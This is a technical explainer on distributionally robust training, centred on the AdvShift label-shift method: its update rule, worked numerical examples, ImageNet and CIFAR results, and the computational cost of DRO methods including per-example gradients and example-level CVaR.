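With 1,000 classes, each class starts with a weight of 0.001. If one class has a loss 1 higher than the others, the additive rule raises its weight by about 0.1, a hundred times its starting weight, while the exponential rule raises it by about 10%, to 0.0011. An additive step size small enough to be safe for 1,000 classes may be too small to move the weights much within one training run.

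The additive method also needs an estimate of every domain's loss. Mohri and colleagues propose drawing one domain at random, multiplying the loss of one of its examples by the number of domains, and setting the estimates for the other domains to zero. The estimates are correct on average, but their bound on the variance grows with the square of the number of domains. With 1,000 classes and a loss of 2, one estimate would be 2,000 and the other 999 would be zero. Drawing one example from every domain reduces the variance a thousandfold but requires a batch of at least 1,000.

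One of their experiments is label group DRO on a small scale. They took the three hardest classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, and made each class a domain. A linear classifier trained on the plain average was 71.2% accurate on shirts, the worst class. Training for the worst mixture of the classes raised this to 74.5%. Accuracy on T-shirts fell from 86.2% to 84.9%, and accuracy on pullovers hardly changed. Shirt accuracy varied by six to eight points, but the figures are averages of 50 runs, so the improvement is probably real.

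### One step of AdvShift

Both earlier methods let the adversary choose any mix of groups. AdvShift keeps the label proportions π near the training proportions p, with the aim that KL(π‖p) stays below r. It starts from equal weights and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random minibatch, as in ordinary training.
2. Multiply the gradient of each example's loss by π(y)/p(y), average, and pass the result to the usual optimiser to update θ.
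3. Set α = 0 if KL(π‖p) is below r, and α = 1 if it is above r.
4. Estimate the loss g(y) of each class from the minibatch.
5. Replace π by (π × p^α)^(1/(1+α)) × exp(η × g) / C, where C makes the new weights add up to one.

The importance weight π(y)/p(y) in step 2 makes the average gradient equal to the gradient for the mix π, even though the images still arrive in their ordinary random order. Drawing images according to π would also work, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this is hard to do in most software that loads ImageNet.

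Steps 3 and 5 replace a hard limit on KL with a penalty. Under a hard limit, the algorithm would have to project π back into the KL ball after each step, which takes far too long with 1,000 classes. AdvShift's adversary instead maximises

Σ_y π(y) × L_y − γ × max(0, KL(π‖p) − r)

The second term is zero inside the ball and grows at a rate γ outside it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a large enough γ gives the same worst proportions as the hard limit. The required size follows from the exponential formula. If the exact solution has temperature t, raising r by a small amount raises the worst-case loss by t times that amount. The adversary therefore gains nothing by leaving the ball if γ is at least t. For losses of 1, 2 and 4 and r = 0.01, γ must be at least 8.94.

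To get step 5, one subtracts a further term, KL(π‖π_old)/(2λ), which keeps the new weights close to the old ones. A larger λ allows larger changes. Setting the derivative to zero outside the ball gives

(1 + α) × log π = log π_old + α × log p + 2λ × g + constant, with α = 2γλ

Dividing by 1 + α and taking the exponential gives the update, with η = 2λ/(1 + α). This kind of update is called mirror ascent. The solution is explicit because the extra term is also a KL divergence. A squared distance would require a numerical search at each step. The paper's formula for η contains the factor 1 + α twice, which looks like a mistake, but this had no practical effect because Zhang and colleagues tuned η directly.

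Inside the ball, α is 0 and step 5 is the same as the group DRO update. Outside it, α is 1 because Zhang and colleagues set 2γλ = 1, and the first factor becomes √(π × p), the geometric mean of the old weights and the training proportions. This pulls π halfway back to p on a logarithmic scale.

### A worked update

Suppose three classes are equally common in training, the current weights are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the class losses are 1, 2 and 4. AdvShift caps the losses at 2 for this calculation, so g = (1, 2, 2). Let η = 0.1 and r = 0.05. The current weights have a KL divergence of 0.069 from the training distribution p, which is above r, so α is 1.

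| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weight π | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| √(π × p) | 0.258 | 0.316 | 0.408 |
| exp(η × g) | 1.105 | 1.221 | 1.221 |
| Product | 0.285 | 0.386 | 0.499 |
| New weight | 0.244 | 0.330 | 0.426 |

The KL divergence falls to 0.025. Class 3 loses weight even though its loss is the highest, because the pull towards equal weights is stronger than the effect of the losses.

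The weights are now inside the ball, so α is 0 in the next step. If the losses stay the same, the KL divergence rises to 0.034, 0.044 and 0.055, and the next pull brings it down to 0.023. The weights leave and re-enter the ball every four steps, and are usually milder than r allows. An exact solution of the penalised problem would stop at the edge, at 0.05, but the update formula excludes the case where the weights are exactly on the edge. Zhang and colleagues say the approximation works well when the weights don't cross the edge often.

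The weights can also stay outside the ball. With α fixed at 1, η determines the strength of the penalty, since γ = 1/(2η), so an η of 0.1 gives γ = 5. If the losses are 1, 2 and 4, there is no cap, and r is 0.01, γ must be at least 8.94 to keep the weights inside the ball. With γ = 5, they settle at a KL divergence of 0.032, about three times the limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest searching for a suitable γ, but in their experiments they tuned only η.

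### Noisy class losses

AdvShift's estimate of a class's loss is the sum of the losses of its images in the minibatch, divided by the number of such images one would expect. This expected number depends on p, which Zhang and colleagues track with a running average, since the exact class counts aren't always available:

p ← 0.999 × p + 0.001 × (class shares in the batch)

A batch loses half its influence after 693 steps, which was about one epoch (one pass through the training data) in the experiments. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, which suggests batches of just under 2,000. With 1,000 classes, each batch would average about two images per class.

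An estimate from two images is very rough. When a batch is expected to contain two images of a class, about 14% of batches contain none, and the estimated loss for that class is then zero. If a batch happens to contain four, the estimate is about twice the true value. If the true class loss is 1 and the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the loss itself. Telling this class from one with a loss of 1.5 takes about 40 batches if the difference must be twice the noise.

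The update adds up the losses in the exponent, so a small η averages the noise over many batches, but it also makes the weights slow to adjust as the network changes. If η is large, a single bad estimate changes the weights a lot. With η = 1, a class whose estimated loss is 8 would have its weight multiplied by almost 3,000, perhaps because of one mislabelled image.

Zhang and colleagues therefore cap each class loss at 2 when they update π, which limits the largest factor to 7.4 when η = 1. The network itself still trains on the full loss. With the cap, the adversary treats a class with a loss of 4 the same as one with a loss of 2. The cap probably also delays the adversary. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9 on each of them, so at first every capped loss is 2, whichever classes are hard.

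AdvShift also adds a small constant to the adversary's weights so that no class's weight reaches zero. Near zero, the KL penalty becomes extremely steep, which makes the updates unstable. A class whose weight is almost zero would also need many steps to recover, because the update inside the ball only multiplies the current weight. The paper describes the constant in one place as added to the weights and in another as added to the gradient updates. The first description must be right, because dividing by C would cancel any number added equally to every entry of g. If the constant is large compared with a typical weight, π stays close to equal proportions and the method turns into balanced training.

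### What the convergence guarantee covers

For a given θ, let F(θ) be the highest value the adversary can reach. With a neural network, F is not convex, and it can have kinks where the worst mix changes abruptly. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure progress by the gradient of a smoothed version of F, called the Moreau envelope. They prove that the average squared length of this gradient over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/4). Reducing the length to ε, and so its square to ε², takes on the order of ε⁻⁸ steps, so halving ε takes 256 times as many steps.

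*Weakly-Convex Concave Min-Max Optimization* (Rafique et al., 2018) gives a faster method than AdvShift. It needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ steps, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. It uses two nested loops, while AdvShift uses a single loop.

Neither guarantee ensures a low worst-case loss. A small gradient shows only that θ is close to a point where small changes stop helping, which could be a poor local minimum. The result for AdvShift also applies to the training objective, not to new images. It assumes that the objective is smooth, which isn't strictly true of a ResNet-50, and that the class losses are bounded, which the cap ensures. It covers an idealised algorithm that solves for π exactly and takes plain gradient steps, with step sizes that depend on T, whereas the experiments used momentum, the approximate choice of α and a fixed number of epochs. The theorem is therefore mostly a check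 that the basic scheme is sound, and the evidence that AdvShift works has to come from experiments.

### Results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with each method and averaged every result over ten runs. They compared AdvShift with ERM, training that gives all classes equal weight, agnostic federated learning, and training on fixed adversarial weights. For each trained model, they measured the error on every class and found the class mix with the highest overall error within a KL threshold τ. This threshold is part of the test and is separate from the training setting r. At τ = 0 the test uses the ordinary class mix, and with no threshold it measures the error on the worst class.

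At large thresholds, AdvShift's worst-case error was about 8 percentage points lower than ERM's on the training images and about 2.5 points lower on the validation images. It also did better than the other three methods. The improvement on the validation images is small relative to ERM's error of about 80% on its worst classes, so a model that does 2.5 points better on those classes still gets most of their images wrong.

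The best radius was r = 0.1. Smaller radii gave smaller improvements, and larger ones made training increasingly unstable. A radius of 0.1 allows one class in 1,000 to become 37 times as common, but the learned weights were much less extreme. Early in training, a small fraction of classes reached nearly twice the average weight, and later the largest weights slowly decreased. If a tenth of the classes have twice the average weight, the KL divergence is 0.044, which is less than half of r.

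The difference between 8 and 2.5 points comes from poor generalisation. The adversary uses only training losses, and the network can reduce these losses by fitting the training images of hard classes more closely. The gap between training and validation results grew with r. Zhang and colleagues do not know why the network generalises badly on hard classes, and list this as an open question.

They also report that r did not predict how robust the model became, even on training images. They suspect that this depends on the data and how flexible the model is. The algorithm may also contribute, because the weights can stay well inside the ball or settle outside it, depending on η, and the cap hides differences between the hardest classes. Another possible reason is that training uses cross-entropy, while the test counts errors. r is therefore better treated as a setting to tune than as the size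 of the shift that the model can withstand.

Validation results were worse when the cap was much higher or lower than its best value, though still better than with ERM. Without the added constant, results got worse quickly as r increased, but too large a constant also made them worse.

### Comparisons with other training weights

Agnostic federated learning did badly on ImageNet. Either its weights changed so slowly that the result resembled ERM, or the step size was so large that training failed. The arithmetic for 1,000 classes would suggest this behavior for an additive update. However, AdvShift differs in two ways, because it uses both an exponential update and a KL limit. Zhang and colleagues also describe the method of Sagawa and colleagues as projected gradient steps, although it uses exponential updates, and did not include it among the baselines. A test with exponential updates and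 no KL limit would have shown how much the limit adds. The instability at larger radii does suggest that the limit helps.

To test fixed weights, Zhang and colleagues took a network trained with ERM, computed the class mixes on which it did worst at KL thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, and trained new networks on those mixes from the start. These networks did much worse than AdvShift, especially on easy classes. Zhang and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that a network struggles if it has to fit difficult patterns too early.

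A simpler explanation is that the worst mix for a model trained with ERM is usually not a good mix to train on. For classifier A on the street camera, the worst mix is all pedestrians. A network trained on that mix would learn to predict "pedestrian" every time and would get every car wrong. The mixes in the experiment were less extreme, but a KL divergence of 3 is still enough to leave out 950 of 1,000 classes. These mixes were also much further from the training mix than AdvShift's radius of 0.1 allows, so the experiment compares strong fixed weights with mild adaptive ones.

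Sagawa and colleagues give a better theoretical reason to prefer adaptive weights. They prove that for convex losses, some fixed weights give the same solution as DRO, although finding them requires solving the DRO problem first. For other losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points and one parameter, DRO reduces the higher of the two losses to 0.6, while training with any fixed weights leaves it at 1.0.

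### How the test mixes were chosen

Zhang and colleagues computed the ImageNet test label distributions from the measured errors rather than taking them from observed shifts. They then reweighted the same validation images to match, so p(x|y) stayed the same. This is a fair test of whether the method does what it aims to do under pure label shift, but in real shifts p(x|y) usually changes too.

Computing the mix from measured errors also makes the worst case look somewhat worse than it is, because the adversary will tend to choose classes whose validation images happened to be unusually hard for the model. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so if the true error on a class is 70%, the measured value has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

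This matters little if each method is tested on its own worst mix, because all are affected similarly. But for one set of plots, Zhang and colleagues describe computing the worst mix for the ERM model and testing every method on it. Any other model would then have a small advantage, because some of the ERM errors that determined the mix were due to chance.

The experiment also covers only hard classes, not rare ones, because ImageNet's training classes are nearly equal in size and its validation classes are exactly equal. Rare classes would be more difficult for AdvShift because a class with a tenth of the average share would appear in only about one batch in five, and each appearance would count about ten times as much in that class's estimated loss.

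### CIFAR-100 and imbalanced data

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using a smaller network, ResNet-18. AdvShift was again consistently better than ERM. Agnostic federated learning did much better than on ImageNet, and at large radii it matched AdvShift. That makes sense, because it trains directly for the worst class and has only a tenth as many class weights to learn here. The network was also too small to fit the training data perfectly. This favours reweighting, because class weights can lose their effect once a network fits every training example.

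Wei and colleagues later tested AdvShift on CIFAR-100 and the ten-class CIFAR-10, after removing images to make some classes rare. The next table gives the lowest accuracy over class mixes within a KL divergence of 1.0 from equal proportions, averaged over five runs. The ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. Logit adjustment corrects an ordinary model's outputs for the class proportions in the training data. DROPS, Wei and colleagues' own method, rescales the outputs to perform well in the worst case.

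| | CIFAR-10, ratio 10 | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 10 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.0% | 43.3% | 27.1% | 6.5% |
| AdvShift | 80.7% | 48.2% | 29.4% | 10.7% |
| Logit adjustment after training | 82.5% | 64.5% | 33.5% | 14.3% |
| DROPS | 86.2% | 75.5% | 45.0% | 25.6% |

AdvShift beat ERM in every case, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, and its average accuracy over the classes stayed within a point of ERM's. This supports the original finding on different data. But both methods that adjust a model only after training did better, by 16 and 27 points on the most imbalanced version of CIFAR-10.

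Part of this difference arises because AdvShift protects against mixes in a ball centred on the training mix, while the test used mixes near equal proportions. If the class sizes fall off exponentially, as is usual for this benchmark, equal proportions have a KL divergence of about 0.91 from the training mix on CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100. If the radius is any smaller than that, AdvShift's uncertainty set doesn't contain even the balanced mix. Logit adjustment targets that mix, and DROPS optimises for the mixes around it. The comparison shows that AdvShift is a poor choice when the training data are very imbalanced and the target is roughly balanced. It is weaker evidence about small shifts around the training mix.

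### Better estimates of the class losses

Several later methods keep the exponential update but change how they estimate the losses. In *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), including one of AdvShift's developers, train a small network on a larger one's predictions. They observe that it is hard to get reliable gradients for a worst-class objective from small batches. Their algorithm updates the class weights from losses on a separate validation set and trains the network for a few steps between updates.

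Measuring each class's loss on the whole validation set addresses two of AdvShift's weaknesses. The losses are less noisy because the validation set contains many more images per class than a single batch. They also reflect performance on images the network hasn't trained on, so the network can't lower them just by memorising the training images of a hard class. The larger network can label the validation images, which helps when labelled data are scarce, but its mistakes then affect the class weights. Using the true labels avoids this but requires more labelled data.

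Another approach is to average each group's loss over time. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, do this when training language models on mathematics problems. Their groups are levels of difficulty, based on how often the model has recently solved each problem. The score S of a group follows

S ← (1 − β) × S + β × (average loss in the batch)

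If the errors in different batches are independent, β = 0.1 reduces the noise to about 23% of its original size. It also adds a delay, since S takes about ten steps to reflect a change. Across three model sizes, their method raised the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of eight attempts by a relative 9% to 13%. Their groups are not labels and change during training, so the result supports the update in general but is not evidence about label shift.

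In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) use groups based on labels. They fine-tuned language models to sort sentences from messages between patients and their care teams into nine categories, such as giving information or making decisions together. The training set had only 448 messages, and some categories were very rare. Ordinary group DRO lowered the three smaller models' F1 score for the categories (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by 1.9 points on average.

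Their own method smooths the losses over time, gives extra weight only to groups that remain hard, and never reduces the weight of the others. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four model sizes, by about one point on average across categories and subcategories. The method changes several parts of group DRO at once, so the smoothing may account for only some of the improvement. AdvShift, by contrast, must reduce the weight of other classes whenever it increases the weight of a hard one, because its weights must add up to one.

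## What has to be computed, and what limits dataset size

Some forms of DRO are too slow for large datasets, while others need little more computation than ordinary training. This depends on what each method computes at every step. Let n be the number of training examples, B the batch size and L the number of classes. From here on, P is the number of network parameters.

In an ordinary training step, the forward pass computes the scores and losses, and the backward pass computes the gradient. In a fully connected network, the forward pass takes about 2 × B × P arithmetic operations and the backward pass about 4 × B × P. Convolutional networks need more because they use each parameter many times per image. A larger n increases the number of steps per epoch but not the computation per step.

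DRO can add several costs to this, and they grow with different quantities:

| Computation | Extra memory | Extra arithmetic per step |
|---|---|---|
| One weight per example | n numbers | About B |
| One weight per class | L numbers | About B + L |
| Drawing batches from weighted examples | About 2n numbers, for a search tree | About B × log₂ n |
| Projecting the weights onto the uncertainty set | n or L numbers | About 30n or 30L, with a one-dimensional search |
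| Searching for harmful inputs in K steps | A copy of the batch | About 4 × K × B × P |
| Keeping per-example gradients | B × P numbers | Little, if the software handles the batch at once |

### Storing weights and drawing examples

Storing one weight per example takes little memory, about 16 MB for four million 4-byte weights. Matching each weight to its example is harder. The training program needs the index of each image it loads, and Zhang and colleagues point out that most data-loading software doesn't supply it. A label adversary needs only the label, which is loaded with the image.

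Weights for single examples also go out of date. With four million examples and batches of 4,096, training computes each example's loss once per epoch, or about every 980 steps, and the network keeps changing in between. A class weight can change whenever the class appears in a batch, which is practically every step with two classes of reasonable size.

The method also has to draw examples in proportion to their weights. With a search tree, drawing one of four million examples takes about 22 comparisons, which is negligible. But large image collections are often stored in big files that the software reads in order, and reading examples from them in random order is slow.

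AdvShift's importance weights avoid this overhead but can add noise. A common measure of the lost information is the effective batch size, which is the batch size B divided by the average squared weight, for weights that average 1. If a tenth of the images have a weight of 2 and the rest have 8/9, roughly as in AdvShift's ImageNet run, a batch of 2,000 has an effective size of about 1,800. An example-level adversary can reduce the effective size much more. Under CVaR at α = 0.01, the worst 1% of examples have a weight of 100 and the others have none, so a batch of 4,096 has an effective size of only 41. Sampling from the adversary's distribution is therefore better justified for example-level methods, which Zhang and colleagues warn can be very unstable with importance weights alone.

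### The cost of a projection

AdvShift uses a penalty to avoid projecting the weights back into the KL ball. Zhang and colleagues timed that projection, using a general-purpose solver from the scientific computing library SciPy to find the point in the ball closest to the current weights in straight-line distance. With 1,000 classes, each projection took more than a minute, even after extensive tuning and with a 1% tolerance on the KL limit. At one minute each, the projections for training a ResNet-50 for 100,000 steps would take about 69 days.

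That is a good reason not to call this solver at every step, but it greatly overstates the difficulty of the problem. If one measures closeness by KL divergence instead of straight-line distance, the projection of weights π onto a KL ball around p has the form

q ∝ (π × p^α)^(1/(1+α))

where α is the smallest nonnegative number for which KL(q‖p) is at most r. The divergence falls as α rises, so a program can find α by repeatedly halving an interval. Thirty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of a billion and need about 30,000 evaluations for 1,000 classes, which takes a few milliseconds at most.

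AdvShift's update already contains the same expression, but with α fixed at 0 or 1. For the weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) from the earlier example and r = 0.05, the exact α is about 0.18, which gives projected weights of (0.22, 0.31, 0.47). Setting α = 1 would give (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), much further inside the ball than necessary. Searching for α would enforce the KL limit exactly and add almost no time, so the projection figure is not a strong argument for replacing the limit with a penalty.

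Even the straight-line version has structure that a general solver doesn't use. Once two numbers are known (one for the KL limit and one that makes the weights sum to 1), each weight can be found from its own one-variable equation. Nested searches for the two numbers would need about a million evaluations, which would take a fraction of a second.

With one weight per example, projections become an obstacle on large datasets. Thirty passes over four million weights take 120 million evaluations, and a simple method would repeat them after every batch. The projection could then easily take longer than the network's forward and backward passes.

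### Searching for harmful inputs

Adversaries that change inputs, as in Wasserstein DRO, require a different computation. To find a harmful version of an image, the program computes how the loss changes with each pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and repeats. Each repetition takes a forward pass and the part of the backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the input, or about 4 × B × P operations.

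With K = 100 repetitions, the limit Konti and colleagues set in their experiments, a step would take up to 68 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary one. This multiple doesn't depend on the number of examples, but ordinary training on a million examples may already take days, so the extra computation would be impractical for most people at that size. A label adversary doesn't change the inputs, so it avoids this extra computation completely.

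### Two accounts of AdvShift's cost

The sources disagree about how much computation AdvShift needs. Zhang and colleagues report that all the methods they compared took "almost the same clock time" on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that AdvShift required much more computation. TableShift is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tabular data (rows and columns, such as survey answers or hospital records). It includes AdvShift under the name adversarial label DRO. Gardner and colleagues wrote that the method requires "sample-level gradients even following the authors' original implementation", and they considered it impractical for their largest datasets.

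They left it out on two tasks, ASSISTments and Public Health Insurance. ASSISTments has 2.1 million training rows, and the model predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Public Health Insurance has 4.0 million, and the model predicts whether a low-income person has public health cover. They ran it on Sepsis, Income and Unemployment, which each have between 1.1 and 1.3 million.

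### Why one backward pass is enough

The published algorithm needs two gradients at each step, one for the adversary and one for the network. Neither requires per-example gradients.

The adversary maximises Σ_y π(y) × L_y, apart from the KL penalty, which doesn't involve the data. The derivative of this sum with respect to π(y) is L_y, so if three classes have losses of 1, 2 and 4, the adversary's gradient is (1, 2, 4). The gradient has one entry per class, however many parameters the network has, and the forward pass has already computed the losses. Every TableShift task has two classes, so the gradient there has two entries, and because the two weights sum to 1, only one of them can be set freely.

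The algorithm listing in the paper writes the adversary's gradient as an average of terms ∇_π ℓ(x, y, θ). Read literally, each term is zero, because an example's loss doesn't depend on π. According to a later explanation in the text, the gradient means the loss of each class in the minibatch.

The network's gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the examples, and the listing writes it that way too:

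(1/B) Σ_i w_i × ∇_θ ℓ_i, with w_i = π(y_i)/p(y_i)

A program that followed this formula term by term would compute B separate gradients, multiply each by its weight and add them up. But the weights don't depend on θ, so the result is the same if one averages the weighted losses first and takes the gradient once:

∇_θ [ (1/B) Σ_i w_i × ℓ_i ]

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, currently 0, and two examples have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)² and weights 0.5 and 2. Their gradients are −2 and −6, and the weighted average of the gradients is (0.5 × (−2) + 2 × (−6))/2 = −6.5. The average weighted loss is 0.25 × (θ − 1)² + (θ − 3)². Its derivative at 0 is also −0.5 − 6 = −6.5.

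In a neural network, the backward pass starts from the derivative of the total loss with respect to each example's scores. A weight of 2 doubles these starting values for its example, and the rest of the pass runs as in ordinary training. For a batch of B examples and L classes, the extra work is B multiplications plus an update of L class weights. With 2,000 images and 1,000 classes, that is perhaps 10,000 operations, while processing the batch with a ResNet-50 takes more than 10 trillion.

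The published algorithm computes the class losses after updating the network, using the new parameters. Implemented literally, this requires a second forward pass on the same batch, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Reusing the losses from the first pass avoids this, and they are only one small update out of date.

The reported clock time also makes it unlikely that the ImageNet experiments used per-example gradients. A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, so the gradient of one image takes 102 MB. A batch of 2,000 would need about 205 GB for the gradients alone. A program probably could not compute and store them in almost the same time as ordinary training.

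### Where the extra cost may have come from

TableShift provides the best evidence that dataset size is not an inherent obstacle for AdvShift. Gardner and colleagues ran label group DRO on all 15 tasks, including the two they considered too large for AdvShift. AdvShift's additions to label group DRO (the KL penalty, the cap on the class losses and the small constant) take only a few operations per class, so it should also be able to handle four million rows.

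So the extra time probably came from the implementation, perhaps from following the weighted sum of gradients term by term, but nobody has established this. Gardner and colleagues don't say which operation took the extra time or how much slower the method was. The README in mlfoundations' *TableShift* (2023), the benchmark's public code repository, covers how to load the datasets and run a training script, but not how long AdvShift takes to run. The original implementation, which Gardner and colleagues mention, may also differ from the algorithm in the paper.

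Per-example gradients don't fully explain the exclusions either. Storing them takes memory for B × P numbers, whether the dataset has 1.3 million rows or 4.0 million. If they fit on the card for Unemployment, they would also fit for ASSISTments with the same network and batch size. They could rule out the larger datasets only by slowing each step so much that training took too long.

Tuning makes that limit easier to reach. Gardner and colleagues gave each method 100 trials on each dataset, varying the settings and training for 5 to 100 epochs per trial. The next table shows how the time adds up if trials average 50 epochs, the batch size is 4,096 and an ordinary step takes 10 milliseconds. The step time and the tenfold slowdown in the last column are illustrative assumptions.

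| Dataset | Training rows | Steps for 100 trials | Time at ordinary speed | Time if each step is ten times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.29 million | 1.6 million | 4.4 hours | 1.8 days |
| ASSISTments | 2.13 million | 2.6 million | 7.2 hours | 3.0 days |
| Public Health Insurance | 4.01 million | 4.9 million | 13.6 hours | 5.7 days |

ASSISTments is only 1.7 times as large as Unemployment, so the cutoff between them seems to reflect limited computing time rather than a size at which the method stops working. A single training run on either would have taken far less time.

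AdvShift also has more settings to tune. An ordinary network in the benchmark has six: learning rate, weight decay, number of layers, layer width, number of epochs and dropout rate. AdvShift adds the adversary's learning rate, the KL radius, the cap on the losses and the small constant. A budget of 100 trials covers ten settings much more thinly than six, so tuning both equally well would take more trials for AdvShift, even if each step took the same time.

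The two excluded datasets have two of the three largest label shifts among the 15 tasks. The share of positive labels falls from 70% to 44% in ASSISTments and rises from 22% to 64% in Public Health Insurance. The benchmark therefore has no AdvShift results for two of the cases where protection against label shift would be most useful.

### What per-example gradients would cost

Some methods do need a separate gradient for each example, and the memory they take can be very large. With B = 4,096, P = 1 million and 4 bytes per number, the gradients of one batch take

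4,096 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 16.4 GB

An ordinary step adds the gradients together as it computes them and keeps only the total, which takes 4 MB. Gardner and colleagues list two kinds of graphics card, with 11 GB and 48 GB of memory. The 16.4 GB would fit only on the larger one.

A network with one million parameters isn't large for this benchmark. The largest network in the tuning range has eight layers of 1,024 units, and the connections between those layers alone have about 7.3 million parameters. Its per-example gradients for a full batch would take 120 GB, too much for either card. The smallest network has one layer of 64 units and, with 50 input features, only about 3,300 parameters, so its gradients would take 54 MB. A tuning run that computes per-example gradients would therefore run out of memory in some trials and not in others.

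The simplest way to save memory is to process the examples one at a time, because the program can discard each 4 MB gradient after use. But a step would then need 4,096 small backward passes instead of one large one. This would be slow, because a graphics card gets its speed from doing thousands of similar calculations at once, and a single row of a table uses only a small part of it.

Vectorised software, which calculates all the per-example gradients together, avoids most of this slowdown. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one example is an outer product, which multiplies every number in the layer's input a by every number in the error signal d from the layer above. The ordinary backward pass computes the same products and adds them up over the batch. The vectorised version does roughly the same arithmetic but stores each example's products separately, so memory becomes the problem.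 Splitting the batch is a reasonable compromise. With 256 examples at a time, the gradients for a million parameters take about 1 GB, and a batch of 4,096 needs 16 passes.

Methods often need only the length of each gradient. The best-known example is training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. It shortens every gradient above a maximum length, then adds noise to the sum. Because each gradient is an outer product, its length is the length of a times the length of d. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the program can compute that length from 2,048 numbers instead of the gradient's million entries.

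Once it knows the lengths, it no longer needs the separate gradients. Suppose the maximum length is 1 and two examples have gradients of length 0.5 and 4. Shortening the second to length 1 means multiplying it by 0.25. The program can give the examples weights of 1 and 0.25 and run a second, weighted backward pass, just as AdvShift does with its class weights. The total cost is about two backward passes, with no large increase in memory. (AdvShift's own cap applies to class losses, so it doesn't involve the lengths of gradients at all.)

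Reweighting with influence functions needs more information than class losses provide. An influence function estimates how the loss on a validation set would change if one training example counted slightly more. A training method can then give more weight to examples that would lower this loss. An example helps if its gradient points the same way as the gradient of the validation loss, after a correction for the curvature of the training loss. Two examples in the same class can have equal losses but opposite influences, so the method needs their gradients.

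Even this method doesn't always have to store the per-example gradients. If the validation vector is fixed, the program only needs its inner product with each gradient, which is one number per example. Forward-mode differentiation, which follows the effect of a small change in θ through the network, produces all B numbers in a single pass. Methods that compare training examples with one another, for instance to find groups with similar gradients, usually need to store the gradients or a compressed version of them. Reducing each gradient from a million numbers to 1,000 random combinations of those numbers would cut the 16.4 GB to 16 MB, with some loss of accuracy.

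### Example-level DRO without a full pass

Example-level DRO is difficult mainly because the worst-case weights depend on every loss in the dataset. The direct method computes all n losses and gradients, finds these weights and takes one step. With four million examples, each update of the network takes about as much computation as a whole epoch of ordinary training.

Levy and colleagues analyse a simple shortcut, which is to find the worst-case weights within each minibatch. With CVaR at α = 0.1 and a batch of 100, the program computes all 100 losses and trains on the ten highest. It can skip the backward pass for the other 90, so a step can take less computation than in ordinary training.

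The shortcut is biased because a small batch may not contain the worst cases. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 10 and the others have a loss of 0. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 10. A batch of ten contains one of the bad examples only about 10% of the time, so the batch estimate averages about 1. The average rises to 6.3 for batches of 100 and 8.8 for batches of 1,000. Levy and colleagues prove that the bias for CVaR is at most on the order of the maximum loss divided by √(αB). Apart from the maximum loss, this bound depends only on αB, the expected number of examples from the worst fraction in a batch, and not on the size of the whole dataset.

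AdvShift doesn't have this bias, because it fixes the class weights before drawing the batch. But its stored weights can be out of date, which can't happen with the batch method.

A method that Namkoong and Duchi proposed in 2016 was one of the starting points for large-scale DRO. It limits the χ² divergence and alternates between updating the network and one stored weight per example, much as AdvShift later did for classes. They had found that stochastic gradient descent on the threshold version of the problem, the χ² counterpart of the CVaR formula, failed to converge in practice. Zhang and colleagues note that Namkoong and Duchi's method assumes one can sample from the adversary's distribution and project onto the uncertainty set.

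The method needs on the order of (1 + ρn)/ε² gradients, where n is the number of training examples, ρ is the limit on the χ² divergence, and ε is the allowed gap from the best worst-case loss. If ρ is about 1/n, this is on the same order as ordinary training. But such a small ρ hardly protects against shift. With 10,000 examples, it adds only about 0.014 standard deviations to the average loss, which is about the size of the sampling error in that average. With ρ = 0.5 and four million examples, ρn is two million. Levy and colleagues point out that when ρ is 1 or more, the guarantee is worse than that of the direct method.

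Their own methods remove the dependence on n. The table gives the number of gradient computations each guarantee requires for convex losses, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | CVaR at level α | χ² divergence of at most ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, using all examples at each step | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| Stochastic gradient descent on the threshold formula | 1/(α²ε²) | No comparable guarantee |
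| Alternating updates with one weight per example | n/ε² | ρn/ε² |
| Methods of Levy and colleagues | 1/(αε²) | ρ/ε³ |

With 1.28 million examples, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the four CVaR guarantees would be about 128 million, 10,000, 128 million and 1,000 gradients. Levy and colleagues also prove that no method can use much fewer than 1/(αε²) gradients in the worst case. The factor 1/α makes sense because only a fraction α of the examples affects the objective, and the program has to process the others to find them.

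To remove the bias, they also tried a multilevel estimator. It usually draws a small batch but occasionally draws a much larger one, which it uses to correct the bias of the small batches. It needs few examples on average, but the occasional large corrections make the gradient noisy. In their experiments, the plain batch method with a well-chosen batch size and learning rate worked better. Its bias became negligible with batches as small as ten, which is much better than in the example above, where 1% of the data accounts for nearly all the loss.

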